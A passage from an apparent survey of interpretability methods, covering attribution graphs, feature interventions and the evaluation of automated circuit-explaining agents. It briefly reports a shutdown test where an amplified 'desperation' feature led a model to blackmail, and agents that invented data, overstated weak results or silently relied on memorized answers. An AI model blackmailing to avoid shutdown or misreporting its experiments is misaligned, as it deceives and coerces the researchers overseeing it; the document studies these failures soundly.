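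In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with attention heads. Their tool displays what a head does across a broad sample of text. They used it to revisit heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had studied on narrow tasks.

The original hypothesis about one attention head was that it measures the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. This was correct, but broad data showed two other behaviors. In long words that the tokenizer splits, the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret". In years, it attends from the last three digits to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

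Even the new description was slightly wrong. The examples suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them the same way. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The examples showed no sign of this limit, but a simple program can run this kind of sweep once someone has thought of it.

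Another head was known for selecting the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On broad data, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, for instance when it classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue. Answering multiple-choice questions was one case of this more general behavior, so the researchers had to broaden their hypothesis, whereas for the line-width head they had to add separate behaviors.

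The broader hypothesis about the answer-selection head is also harder to test. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single job but admit that they can't yet describe it precisely. If they had a description precise enough to be proved wrong, automation could do most of the checking by testing it against every example in the dataset, perhaps with a language model as the grader.

A third head shows how an exception can lead to a better hypothesis. It often attends between places, people and teams, so an obvious guess was that it attends from teams to their own players. But in one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. The researchers began to suspect that the head picks out things that don't belong together. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign.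 In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

The 98% result on controlled sentences is strong, but when the researchers returned to ordinary text, many examples didn't clearly fit the pattern. They consider the pattern only part of what the head does with places. An agent could probably have made the same progress, since a language model can also identify the team Kidd played for and write test sentences quickly. But it could just as easily have stopped at the 98% result without checking ordinary text.

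Broad data can also show that a mechanism is more general than the first prompt suggested. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in astronomical tables and academic citations, which contained no written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps predict that the year ends in 5. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the analysts replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. From the prompt "36+59" alone, they could have concluded that the feature was only for written sums.

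### Beyond the single graph

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Part of the effect of one feature on another comes from a fixed weight between them, so in principle an analyst could draw a single map for all inputs. The trouble is interference. Millions of features share the same running total, so many pairs have large weights although they are never active together, and those weights have no effect on what the model does. To filter them out, the researchers multiplied each fixed weight V by a measure of how the two features are active together:

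adjusted weight = V × mean(source activation × target activation) / mean(target activation)

Suppose two source features each have a fixed weight of 2 to the same target, whose activation is 1 on the first two of four tokens and 0 on the others. The first source's activation is 3 on the same two tokens, so its adjusted weight is 2 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 6. The second source's activation is 3 only on the other two tokens, so its adjusted weight is 0. The adjustment removes connections that never matter in practice, but it also removes the connection from any feature that always suppresses its target, because the two are never active together. For addition, the researchers avoided much of the problem by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 received input from lookup features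 for 7 + 8 and 6 + 9.

A hypothesis about one model may also fail to hold for others. Several groups have tested whether other language models plan rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that in Gemma2 9B, a feature for words rhyming with "night" tends to be active at the end of a couplet's first line and again on the newline after it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on the newline, and changing the model's activations there doesn't change the rhyme. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), examined three model families at more than ten sizes. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line boundary, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on it.

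In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later, and that representation also influences the words leading up to it. Being able to predict the word from the activations isn't enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could predict many future tokens, although the task needs no planning. On rhyming couplets, Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones did not shape the line to fit it. They seem closer to the improvisation that Anthropic's team had expected from Claude.

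The Qwen-3 models showed planning over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen labeled a subset of graphs by hand, then turned their observations into a rule that a program could apply to every example. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. The rule found much the same features as the manual search.

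Across the whole dataset, switching off the planning features made "an" less likely when "an" was correct, but had almost no effect when the right article was "a". The "accountant" graph could not have shown this limit. It appears that the plan is needed mainly to override the model's usual bias toward the more common "a".

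## Testing the hypothesis by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so even an analyst who reads the graph correctly may form a hypothesis that is false of the original model. Software can run interventions on the original model to test the hypothesis, but someone has to design an intervention that could prove it wrong.

### How the two models can differ

A transcoder learns only to match outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two mechanisms would pass an output-matching test equally well if they always produced the same output.

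Suppose a model receives four yes-or-no values, a, b, c and d, and has to detect when a differs from b and c differs from d. It might check the two pairs in one layer and combine the results in the next. A transcoder could instead learn an early feature for each of the four combinations that meet the condition, and write the answer directly from those features. The transcoder's answer would be right on every input, but its graph would not show the intermediate step of checking each pair.

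*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a small model whose true circuit is known, and reports that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. If the same thing happens in them, the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" could partly reflect a step through Texas that the transcoder skipped.

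Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over later layers, more in size than in direction. They also switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A graph is therefore a good source of predictions, though many individual predictions could still fail.

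### Suppressing and swapping groups in the Dallas example

To test the claim that the model reaches "Austin" through "Texas", an analyst can suppress "Texas". If the claim is right, this should weaken "say Austin" but not "say a capital", because that group gets its input from "capital". The model should still tend to name a capital, but Austin should become less likely.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in turn and found the main effects that the graph implied. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. The groups that hardly changed are also useful evidence, because general damage to the model would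 probably have weakened them too.

The swap that produced "Sacramento" suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. As with the automatically found groups, producing the right new answer is much stronger evidence than losing the old one. Swaps with other places also worked, although places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the circuit.

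The swap leaves the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in place. The experiment shows that the middle step can control the answer, but not how much that step contributed to the original answer, especially since the analysts chose how strongly to activate the new features.

### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure called constrained patching:

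1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the output of each MLP layer.
2. Choose a feature, a range of layers and a multiplier M for the feature's activation.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate a new MLP output in which the feature contributes M times its usual amount.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and run the rest of the model from the end of the range, with attention patterns fixed.

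If the feature's activation is a, and it writes the direction d to a given layer, the calculation in step 3 is

new output = old output + (M − 1) × a × d

For an activation of 6, setting M to 0 subtracts 6d, which removes the feature's contribution. Setting M to −1 subtracts 12d, which reverses it.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. Suppose a feature contributes 4 units to layer 2 and 2 units to layer 3, and the original model computes those 2 units from the 4 in layer 2. If an analyst removes the 4 units and lets the model run on, layer 3 also loses its 2 units. Subtracting those 2 units separately would then remove 4 units from layer 3 instead of 2.

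The drawback of constrained patching is that later MLP layers within the patched range cannot respond to the change. Iterative patching recalculates the features in that range so they can respond, but errors can build up with each recalculation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because it makes a more precise change. They fix attention patterns in their experiments, as in the graphs, so the results exclude any effect the change would have had on those patterns.

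### Choosing the layers and the strength

A short range of layers leaves out much of what a feature writes, while a long one can cover the later features that should respond. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features mostly act through features for saying "A", "DA" and "DAG", which are in layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range grew. A program can easily try every range, but the researchers typically used the one with the largest effect, which biases the test in favor of the hypothesis.

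The researchers also had to choose how strongly to intervene. Setting features to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so they multiplied activations by negative numbers. Suppressing the group for saying "A" had only a minor effect on the acronym with a multiplier of −1, but a visible one with −5. This group contains one feature, whereas the group for saying "D" contains six, so a weak result at one strength doesn't prove that a step is unimportant. When they added features from another prompt, they often needed activations well above the features' usual level. They describe their choices as somewhat ad hoc and suspect that the experiments capture each mechanism only in part.

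A large change to a model's features can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. One safeguard is to make the same change to random features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for the Qwen-3 models that write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". On examples the models had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made a correct "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features by five did not improve performance. Setting random features to zero sometimes made performance worse. This control is therefore even more important for an experiment that only breaks a behavior than for one that repairs it.

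### Agreements that prove nothing

Some of a graph's predictions hold whatever mechanism the original model uses. In the earlier example, a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 6 and a linear weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. If an analyst changes the activation to −6 and keeps everything between the two features fixed, the input to the "Texas" feature must fall by 18, because the experiment only repeats the calculation that produced the edge.

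Ameisen and colleagues say that direct effects like this almost have to agree with the graph when attention is fixed, and are guaranteed to agree when the patched range ends at the target's layer. The experiment therefore mainly tests the knock-on effects. The table applies this distinction to the suppression of "Dallas".

| Result | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Texas" weakens within the patched range | Nothing, because the method guarantees it |
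| "Texas" weakens after the patched range | Whether mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the direct effect |
| "Say Austin" weakens after the patched range | Whether the path through "Texas" exists in the original model |
| The model names another state's capital | Whether the path matters for the answer |

The weakening of "Texas" is therefore one of the less convincing results, although it is the easiest to picture. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are simple to interpret and don't have this problem. An automated system that scored a hypothesis by counting confirmed edges would have to exclude the guaranteed ones, or it could give a high score to a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

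### What to settle before the experiment

Lindsey and colleagues followed the rule of fixing labels and groups before seeing any results. This rule matters most when the results are mixed. Suppose that suppressing "Dallas" weakens 12 features in a later group and strengthens the other 8. An analyst who could still redraw the groups might find a reason to move the 8 elsewhere, which would make the mixed result look clear.

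The rule doesn't cover the layer range or the strength, which researchers often adjust while looking at the effects. Ameisen and colleagues also call their validation very coarse, because they usually changed whole groups and checked only the direction of the effects. A pipeline could make the test stricter by fixing and recording every setting in advance, along with the predicted size of each effect.

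Even a sensible label can lead to a wrong prediction. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues describe two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both had example texts about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature fed later features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

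Goel and colleagues then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could tell such features apart. They gave it ten sets of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed, and asked it to rank them. A score of 0 meant it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5. With only the example texts, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. When the researchers added the promoted tokens and the later features that each one feeds, using the adjusted weights described in the previous section, the score improved to 0.355, but even with this evidence the suppression experiment remains necessary.

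The same difficulty arises with more serious behavior. The researchers amplified several similar-looking "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test where an assistant facing shutdown can blackmail someone, and only one of the features made the model resort to blackmail.

### Ruling out rival explanations

An intervention can produce the result a hypothesis predicts even when a simpler explanation is correct. In the Qwen-3 study, the "accountant" feature might have raised the probability of "an" directly, because the direction it writes resembles the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while freezing all the others. The amplification then hurt as often as it helped, so direct effects could not explain the result. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but they consider this implausible because they found similar planning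 in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on the number that follows it.

In their November 2025 study of harmful framing, Goel and colleagues considered a longer list of rival explanations for why Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the 129 questions fell from 100% to 48.1%. Each question had two options, so a score near 50% could mean that the model was choosing at random, or that it computed the correct answer but gave the other one about half the time.

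The analysts first asked whether the harmful sentence changed what the model represented as true. "Correct answer" features, which are normally active on the right option, were less active than usual. In 93% of cases, though, they were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model apparently still represented most of the correct answers as correct.

The second possibility was that attention heads still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. In that case, the heads would have kept attending mainly to the right option, but they frequently attended to the wrong one, which ruled out a late reversal.

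The remaining explanation was interference with attention itself. The feature that stood out is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this "refuse and redirect" feature is what restored accuracy to 93%. The analysts got the same result when they suppressed only its influence on where some middle-layer heads attend. This narrower experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, because suppressing a refusal feature everywhere could make a model more cooperative in several ways.

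They then asked how the feature drew attention away from the right answer. It interacted strongly with features that detect harmful phrases, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. This would reduce attention to an option that looked harmful, and the correct option may well look harmful after an announcement of bad intent. The feature's interaction with the "correct answer" features, a natural guess for the mechanism, was negligible.

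If so, making the correct option look less harmful should also have restored accuracy, but it did not consistently do so. Making the wrong option look more harmful did raise accuracy to 81%. The analysts suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so that suppressing one feature is not enough. They also found that the part of the computation their features fail to capture interacts with the refusal feature. Their account is preliminary, and this mismatch makes the last step less certain than the others.

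Software could have made all of these measurements, but the analysts came up with the rival explanations and, for each one, an observation that would come out differently if that explanation were true.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave that work to an agent. Their system, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives a circuit whose components have already been identified and has to find out what each one does.

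AgenticInterpBench scores agents on 84 small transformers containing 163 components with known roles. The transformers come from InterpBench, an earlier collection made by compiling short programs into transformers and retraining them to have more realistic weights. The programs perform simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and each step of a program still corresponds to a particular component after retraining. An agent is less likely to have seen the answers in its training data than if it were tested on published circuits.

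One of these models reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head then averages the marks. HyVE takes one component at a time and goes through a loop:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans how to examine the component, writes code to do it, runs the code and summarizes the results.
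2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes one testable claim about the component's role, taking account of any claims it has already rejected.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, states the expected result, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If the result is ambiguous, its instructions tell it to prefer rejection.

If a claim is rejected, the agent returns to step 2. It can try up to three hypotheses for each component and run code up to five times in each observation or validation stage. If no hypothesis succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After covering all the components, the agent tags each with its general role, writes a short description of what the component does, and infers the task the whole circuit performs.

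The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that the example MLP layer's output for "x" differed greatly from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly alike. It proposed that the layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output for an "x" with the output for a different letter, and did the reverse. The swaps had about 97% and 99% of the effect expected from changing the letter itself, so the agent accepted the hypothesis.

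The table gives the results with four language models. The last two rows are human ratings of 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
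| Hypothesis follows from observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The scores for role tags are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the more common tag for each type of component would score 64%. Three of the five tags apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention components. Of the 120 MLP components, 72 are "mappers", which transform each position separately, and 32 of the 43 attention components are "aggregators", which combine information from several positions. The best result is well above 64%, but Qwen3-Coder's is only slightly above it.

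GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the role and task descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted. Khan and colleagues checked these judges against two people, who scored 68 role descriptions and 40 task descriptions without knowing which model had written each one. The judges' scores agreed well with the people's, with kappa values of 0.76 for roles and 0.80 for tasks. The two people agreed with each other more closely, at 0.83 and 0.96.

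### Why validation was the weak step

With each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the agent's 17 rated hypotheses followed fully from its observations. The agent more often went wrong in designing the experiment or getting its code to run.

For one model that flags spam keywords, the agent proposed that an MLP layer combines information from earlier tokens. It planned to change the layer's output at spam words, switch off one neuron and see whether performance fell. A fall would show that the layer matters, but not whether it uses earlier tokens.

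The attention head in the "x" example shows how such a gap can affect the conclusion. The agent planned to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the model lost track of the fraction. That tests whether the head is needed, but not how it calculates the fraction. One of HyVE's descriptions wrongly stated that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions, when it actually attends equally to every position so far. For c, x, a, equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, which is correct. If the head put 80% of its attention on the "x" and 10% on each of the other letters, the result would be 0.8. Forcing the head to attend equally to every position so far could have separated the two explanations, because a head that already does so would be unaffected.

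Good plans also produced no results when the code failed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only about half of its code runs finished without errors, and it left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but planned weaker experiments. Common coding mistakes included mismatched array shapes, incorrect use of the supplied functions and failing to account for the token that marks the start of the text. Khan and colleagues think better supporting software could prevent many of these errors, but it would not fix an experiment that tests the wrong claim.

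They also ran HyVE without the validation step. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. The smaller drop with GPT-5.4 is to be expected, because so much of the code failed with that model.

The ratings behind this diagnosis cover only 17 components, and a single author rated how well the hypotheses followed from the observations. The results support the claim that these agents were better at proposing plausible roles than at testing them. They do not show that the agents' first proposals were usually correct, because a hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong.

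An agent may also skip the test. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has examined the mechanism.

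### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B had learned through ordinary training. The circuit has ten components and helps the model add three numbers, A + B + C. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the last token, and one later MLP layer builds something useful for the sum. The other four components seem to represent or promote the answer, but removing them has little or no effect. The researchers included these four to see whether the agent would mistake a signal that accompanies the answer for one that causes it.

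Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best task descriptions on the small transformers, but here it often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes. The ranking is uncertain because it comes from only one circuit, but the reversal suggests that success on small, tidy circuits may not carry over to a model with redundant parts.

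Redundancy also makes a negative result hard to interpret. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, first proposed that one head was the main carrier of the number C. It removed the head, found no loss of accuracy and rejected the hypothesis. An analyst who stopped there would have concluded that the head did nothing. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two others were missing, and a second experiment supported this. In the researchers' own tests, suppressing those two heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 41%, and removing the backup as well reduced it to 12%.

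### What the agent leaves to people

For now, Khan and colleagues see such agents as a way to help human researchers by proposing roles, designing tests and looking for mechanisms that earlier studies missed. They advise against accepting a plausible explanation without a successful causal test, and want incomplete or failed experiments kept visible for human review. This matters in HyVE because it can keep a component's last hypothesis after three failures, and the final description may read as confidently as one that passed its test.

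A reviewer would need to see the hypothesis, the experiment and the result together, and ask whether a different mechanism could have produced the same result. People find this hard to judge consistently. When the two raters assessed whether the agents' plans tested their hypotheses, their kappa was only 0.37, far below their agreement on the finished descriptions. Khan and colleagues chose not to make this rating an official benchmark measure and left a more reliable automatic version to future work.

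## Checking an automated analysis

An agent that has explained a circuit typically reports a list of components, a short description of what each one does and a summary of its evidence. Someone then has to decide how much of the report to believe. A common way to judge an agent is to run it on circuits that researchers have already explained and count how often its explanations agree with theirs. Haklay and colleagues did this with their own agent, which scored fairly well, and then looked for reasons the agreement might mean less than it seemed.

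### The agent and the six published circuits

For each component, the agent starts with 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It can look up which tokens an attention head attends to, run patching experiments on the component, and apply the logit lens, a calculation that shows which next tokens the component's output favors. It can write its own prompts for any of these experiments.

The best known of the six circuits handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". In the published explanation, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

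Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the name movers. The agent found that this head attends mainly to the person who isn't giving anything, then tested how far the pattern extends. It tried phrases such as "talked to", reversed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients but not companies.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Model | Components | Published roles |
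|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | The last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored Objects | The color of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
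| Entity Tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

An LLM judge, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published role that fitted it best. The first score is the share of components that the judge matched to the right role. The second does the same for the agent's descriptions of whole groups. The third measures how closely the agent's groups match the published ones, regardless of how the agent described them.

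The agent was competitive on these scores but usually fell short of a perfect match. A much simpler one-shot system did about as well. In that system, Claude Opus 4.1 read a fixed set of results for each component and wrote a description in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, but they gave it no consistent advantage.

Some scores are also easier to achieve than they look. Of the 64 heads listed for Entity Tracking, 40 have the same published role, so a system that gave every head that role would score 62.5% on the first measure. In Greater-Than, all the attention heads have one role and all the MLP layers have the other, so a system could group these components perfectly without running an experiment.

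### Doubtful answers in the literature

The agent sometimes had good reason to disagree with a published explanation. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might still attend to the previous token more consistently on IOI prompts, but the general label seems too strong.

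They found a similar problem in Entity Tracking. Its largest group has 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to find the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. The researchers ran three tests on each head over 500 prompts. The table shows four of the heads.

| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output most favors a wrong object from the prompt | Patching makes the right answer more likely |
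|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

A value fetcher should score high in the first column and low in the other two. Head 18.3 fits this description well, but head 24.5 usually favors a wrong object, so an agent that described head 24.5 accurately could lose points for it. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the right object on more than half of the prompts.

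Human explanations can be wrong, so they are an imperfect answer key, just as human groupings are an imperfect standard for supernodes. When an agent contradicts a component's published role, the reviewer has to test the component before deciding which is wrong.

### What a matching conclusion hides

Researchers can reach the same conclusion in very different ways, but the scores measure only the conclusion. Haklay and colleagues examined the agent's transcripts and found that it often tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompt and revised them. The one-shot system could do neither. They consider this an advantage of the agent, but the scores cannot reflect it.

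A match can also hide a contradiction, as in the agent's report on head 9.9. The agent describes the head as promoting the recipient's name, which is close to the published role. It also claims that the head carries information about position and structure rather than the name's identity, because patching did not transfer specific names. This claim is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself, or with the agent's own logit lens results, in which the head's output strongly favored the name it attended to. A judge choosing among six roles would probably still pick "name mover", so the contradiction would not lower the agent's score.

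### Memorized and guessed answers

The published answers may also be in the agent's training data. Haklay and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, along with their roles, and wrongly added only two heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but with more mistakes.

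The agent's ordinary work did not make this obvious. Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, although one from the one-shot system did contain the phrase "name mover". Its answers were also imperfect, which could have suggested that it was working them out.

Guessing is harder to rule out than memorization. When the researchers asked about Entity Tracking, Claude always said it did not know the circuit, but it still often produced a plausible outline that was broadly consistent with the published mechanism. In this outline, early heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the right box and retrieve the object. Few circuits have well-documented explanations, and most of these circuits perform simple tasks, so a model trained on the literature has a good chance of guessing what the parts do.

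To find out whether the systems used their evidence at all, the researchers corrupted it. They shuffled each experimental result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The system receives the true result at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Both systems did much worse on the IOI task once α rose above 0.7, so they were not simply repeating the published answer. Their scores hardly changed at lower values of α, perhaps because they relied on memory or could still infer the true result despite the noise.

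A rough calculation shows that the second is possible. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, that name gets at least 24% on every prompt, while a random token gets about 56%. But the random token changes from prompt to prompt, so a system that compared ten prompts could still find the pattern.

A sharper test would change the correct answer instead of obscuring it. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated laboratories, changes the laboratory's hidden state but keeps the agent's instructions word for word the same. An agent that relies on memory will report the old answer. In 8 of the 10 altered cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new state. A reviewer could adapt this to circuits by giving the agent results from one IOI head under the name of another. If the agent describes the named head rather than the one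 that produced the results, it is using memory.

Reviewers can also search the transcript for details that the agent could not have obtained from its materials. *ReproBAIT* (2026) did this for agents rebuilding biological AI tools from papers. A language model flagged 7 of 72 attempts as clear cases of recall and 17 more as suggestive, and most of the flagged attempts involved the same tool. But the absence of such details doesn't rule out recall, since Claude left so few traces of what it knew about IOI.

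The safest approach is to test agents on circuits they can't have read about, such as those in the small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test HyVE. They left out the two IOI tasks in the original collection. For their test on Llama-3-8B, they used a circuit published after the reported training cutoffs of the language models that ran the agent, though this safeguard won't hold for newer models trained on later papers.

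### Swapping components with the same role

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies from there. The software swaps the first set between two heads and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, then does the same with the second set. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes, measured over 40 prompts. If the first swap changes the probabilities by 0.06 and the second by 0.14, the distance is 0.10.

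The researchers then calculate a silhouette score, the measure that *ADAG* used for its clusters. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other heads in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

In an invented example with four heads, A and B copy names, and C and D steer attention away from a name. The distance between A and B is 0.1, as is the distance between C and D. Every other pair is 0.5 apart.

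| Proposed groups | a for head A | b for head A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The other three heads get the same scores as A, so the first grouping clearly does better on the test. The results for real circuits are much less clear.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
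|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Greater-Than is missing because the test covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit share one role. In the other five circuits, both systems beat random grouping, but their average scores are near or below zero. Even the published groups score only 0.02 on Colored Objects, so either those groups are not very coherent or the test doesn't measure what their members have in common. The agent's best run on Acronyms beat the published groups, but it was the best of 15 attempts at sorting just eight heads.

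For four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher on this test also tended to agree better with the published ones, but for Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. The test may therefore be most useful for choosing between several runs of an agent on a new circuit, where there is no published grouping to compare against.

This test can't replace the other checks, because it doesn't assess the descriptions. An agent could group the right heads, explain their function completely wrongly, and get the same score. An agent that remembered the published IOI groups would also do well. Redundancy could also distort the results, since exchanging two heads that hardly affect the output will change little, whatever they do. And two heads with the same job in different layers may fail the test because the later one relies on information not yet available at the earlier layer. Haklay and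 colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and do not expect it to solve all the problems they found.

### Failures in everyday use

Researchers who work with agents every day report more basic problems. In Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), Bissell, Byun and Balsam write that the agents they used for several months of interpretability experiments were biased towards optimism. An agent that could not get a dataset might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Another might describe a weak result as "meaningful signal", or report the one input in 100 that worked. Agents also accepted results that were too good to be true, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug.

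Programmers can catch many of a coding agent's mistakes by running tests, but no equivalent test shows whether an experiment's conclusion is right. Goodfire therefore has a second agent criticize the first one's work, sometimes while the experiment is still running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. The company also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as replication. This protects well against one-off bugs but less well against memorization, because copies of one model have memorized the same papers.

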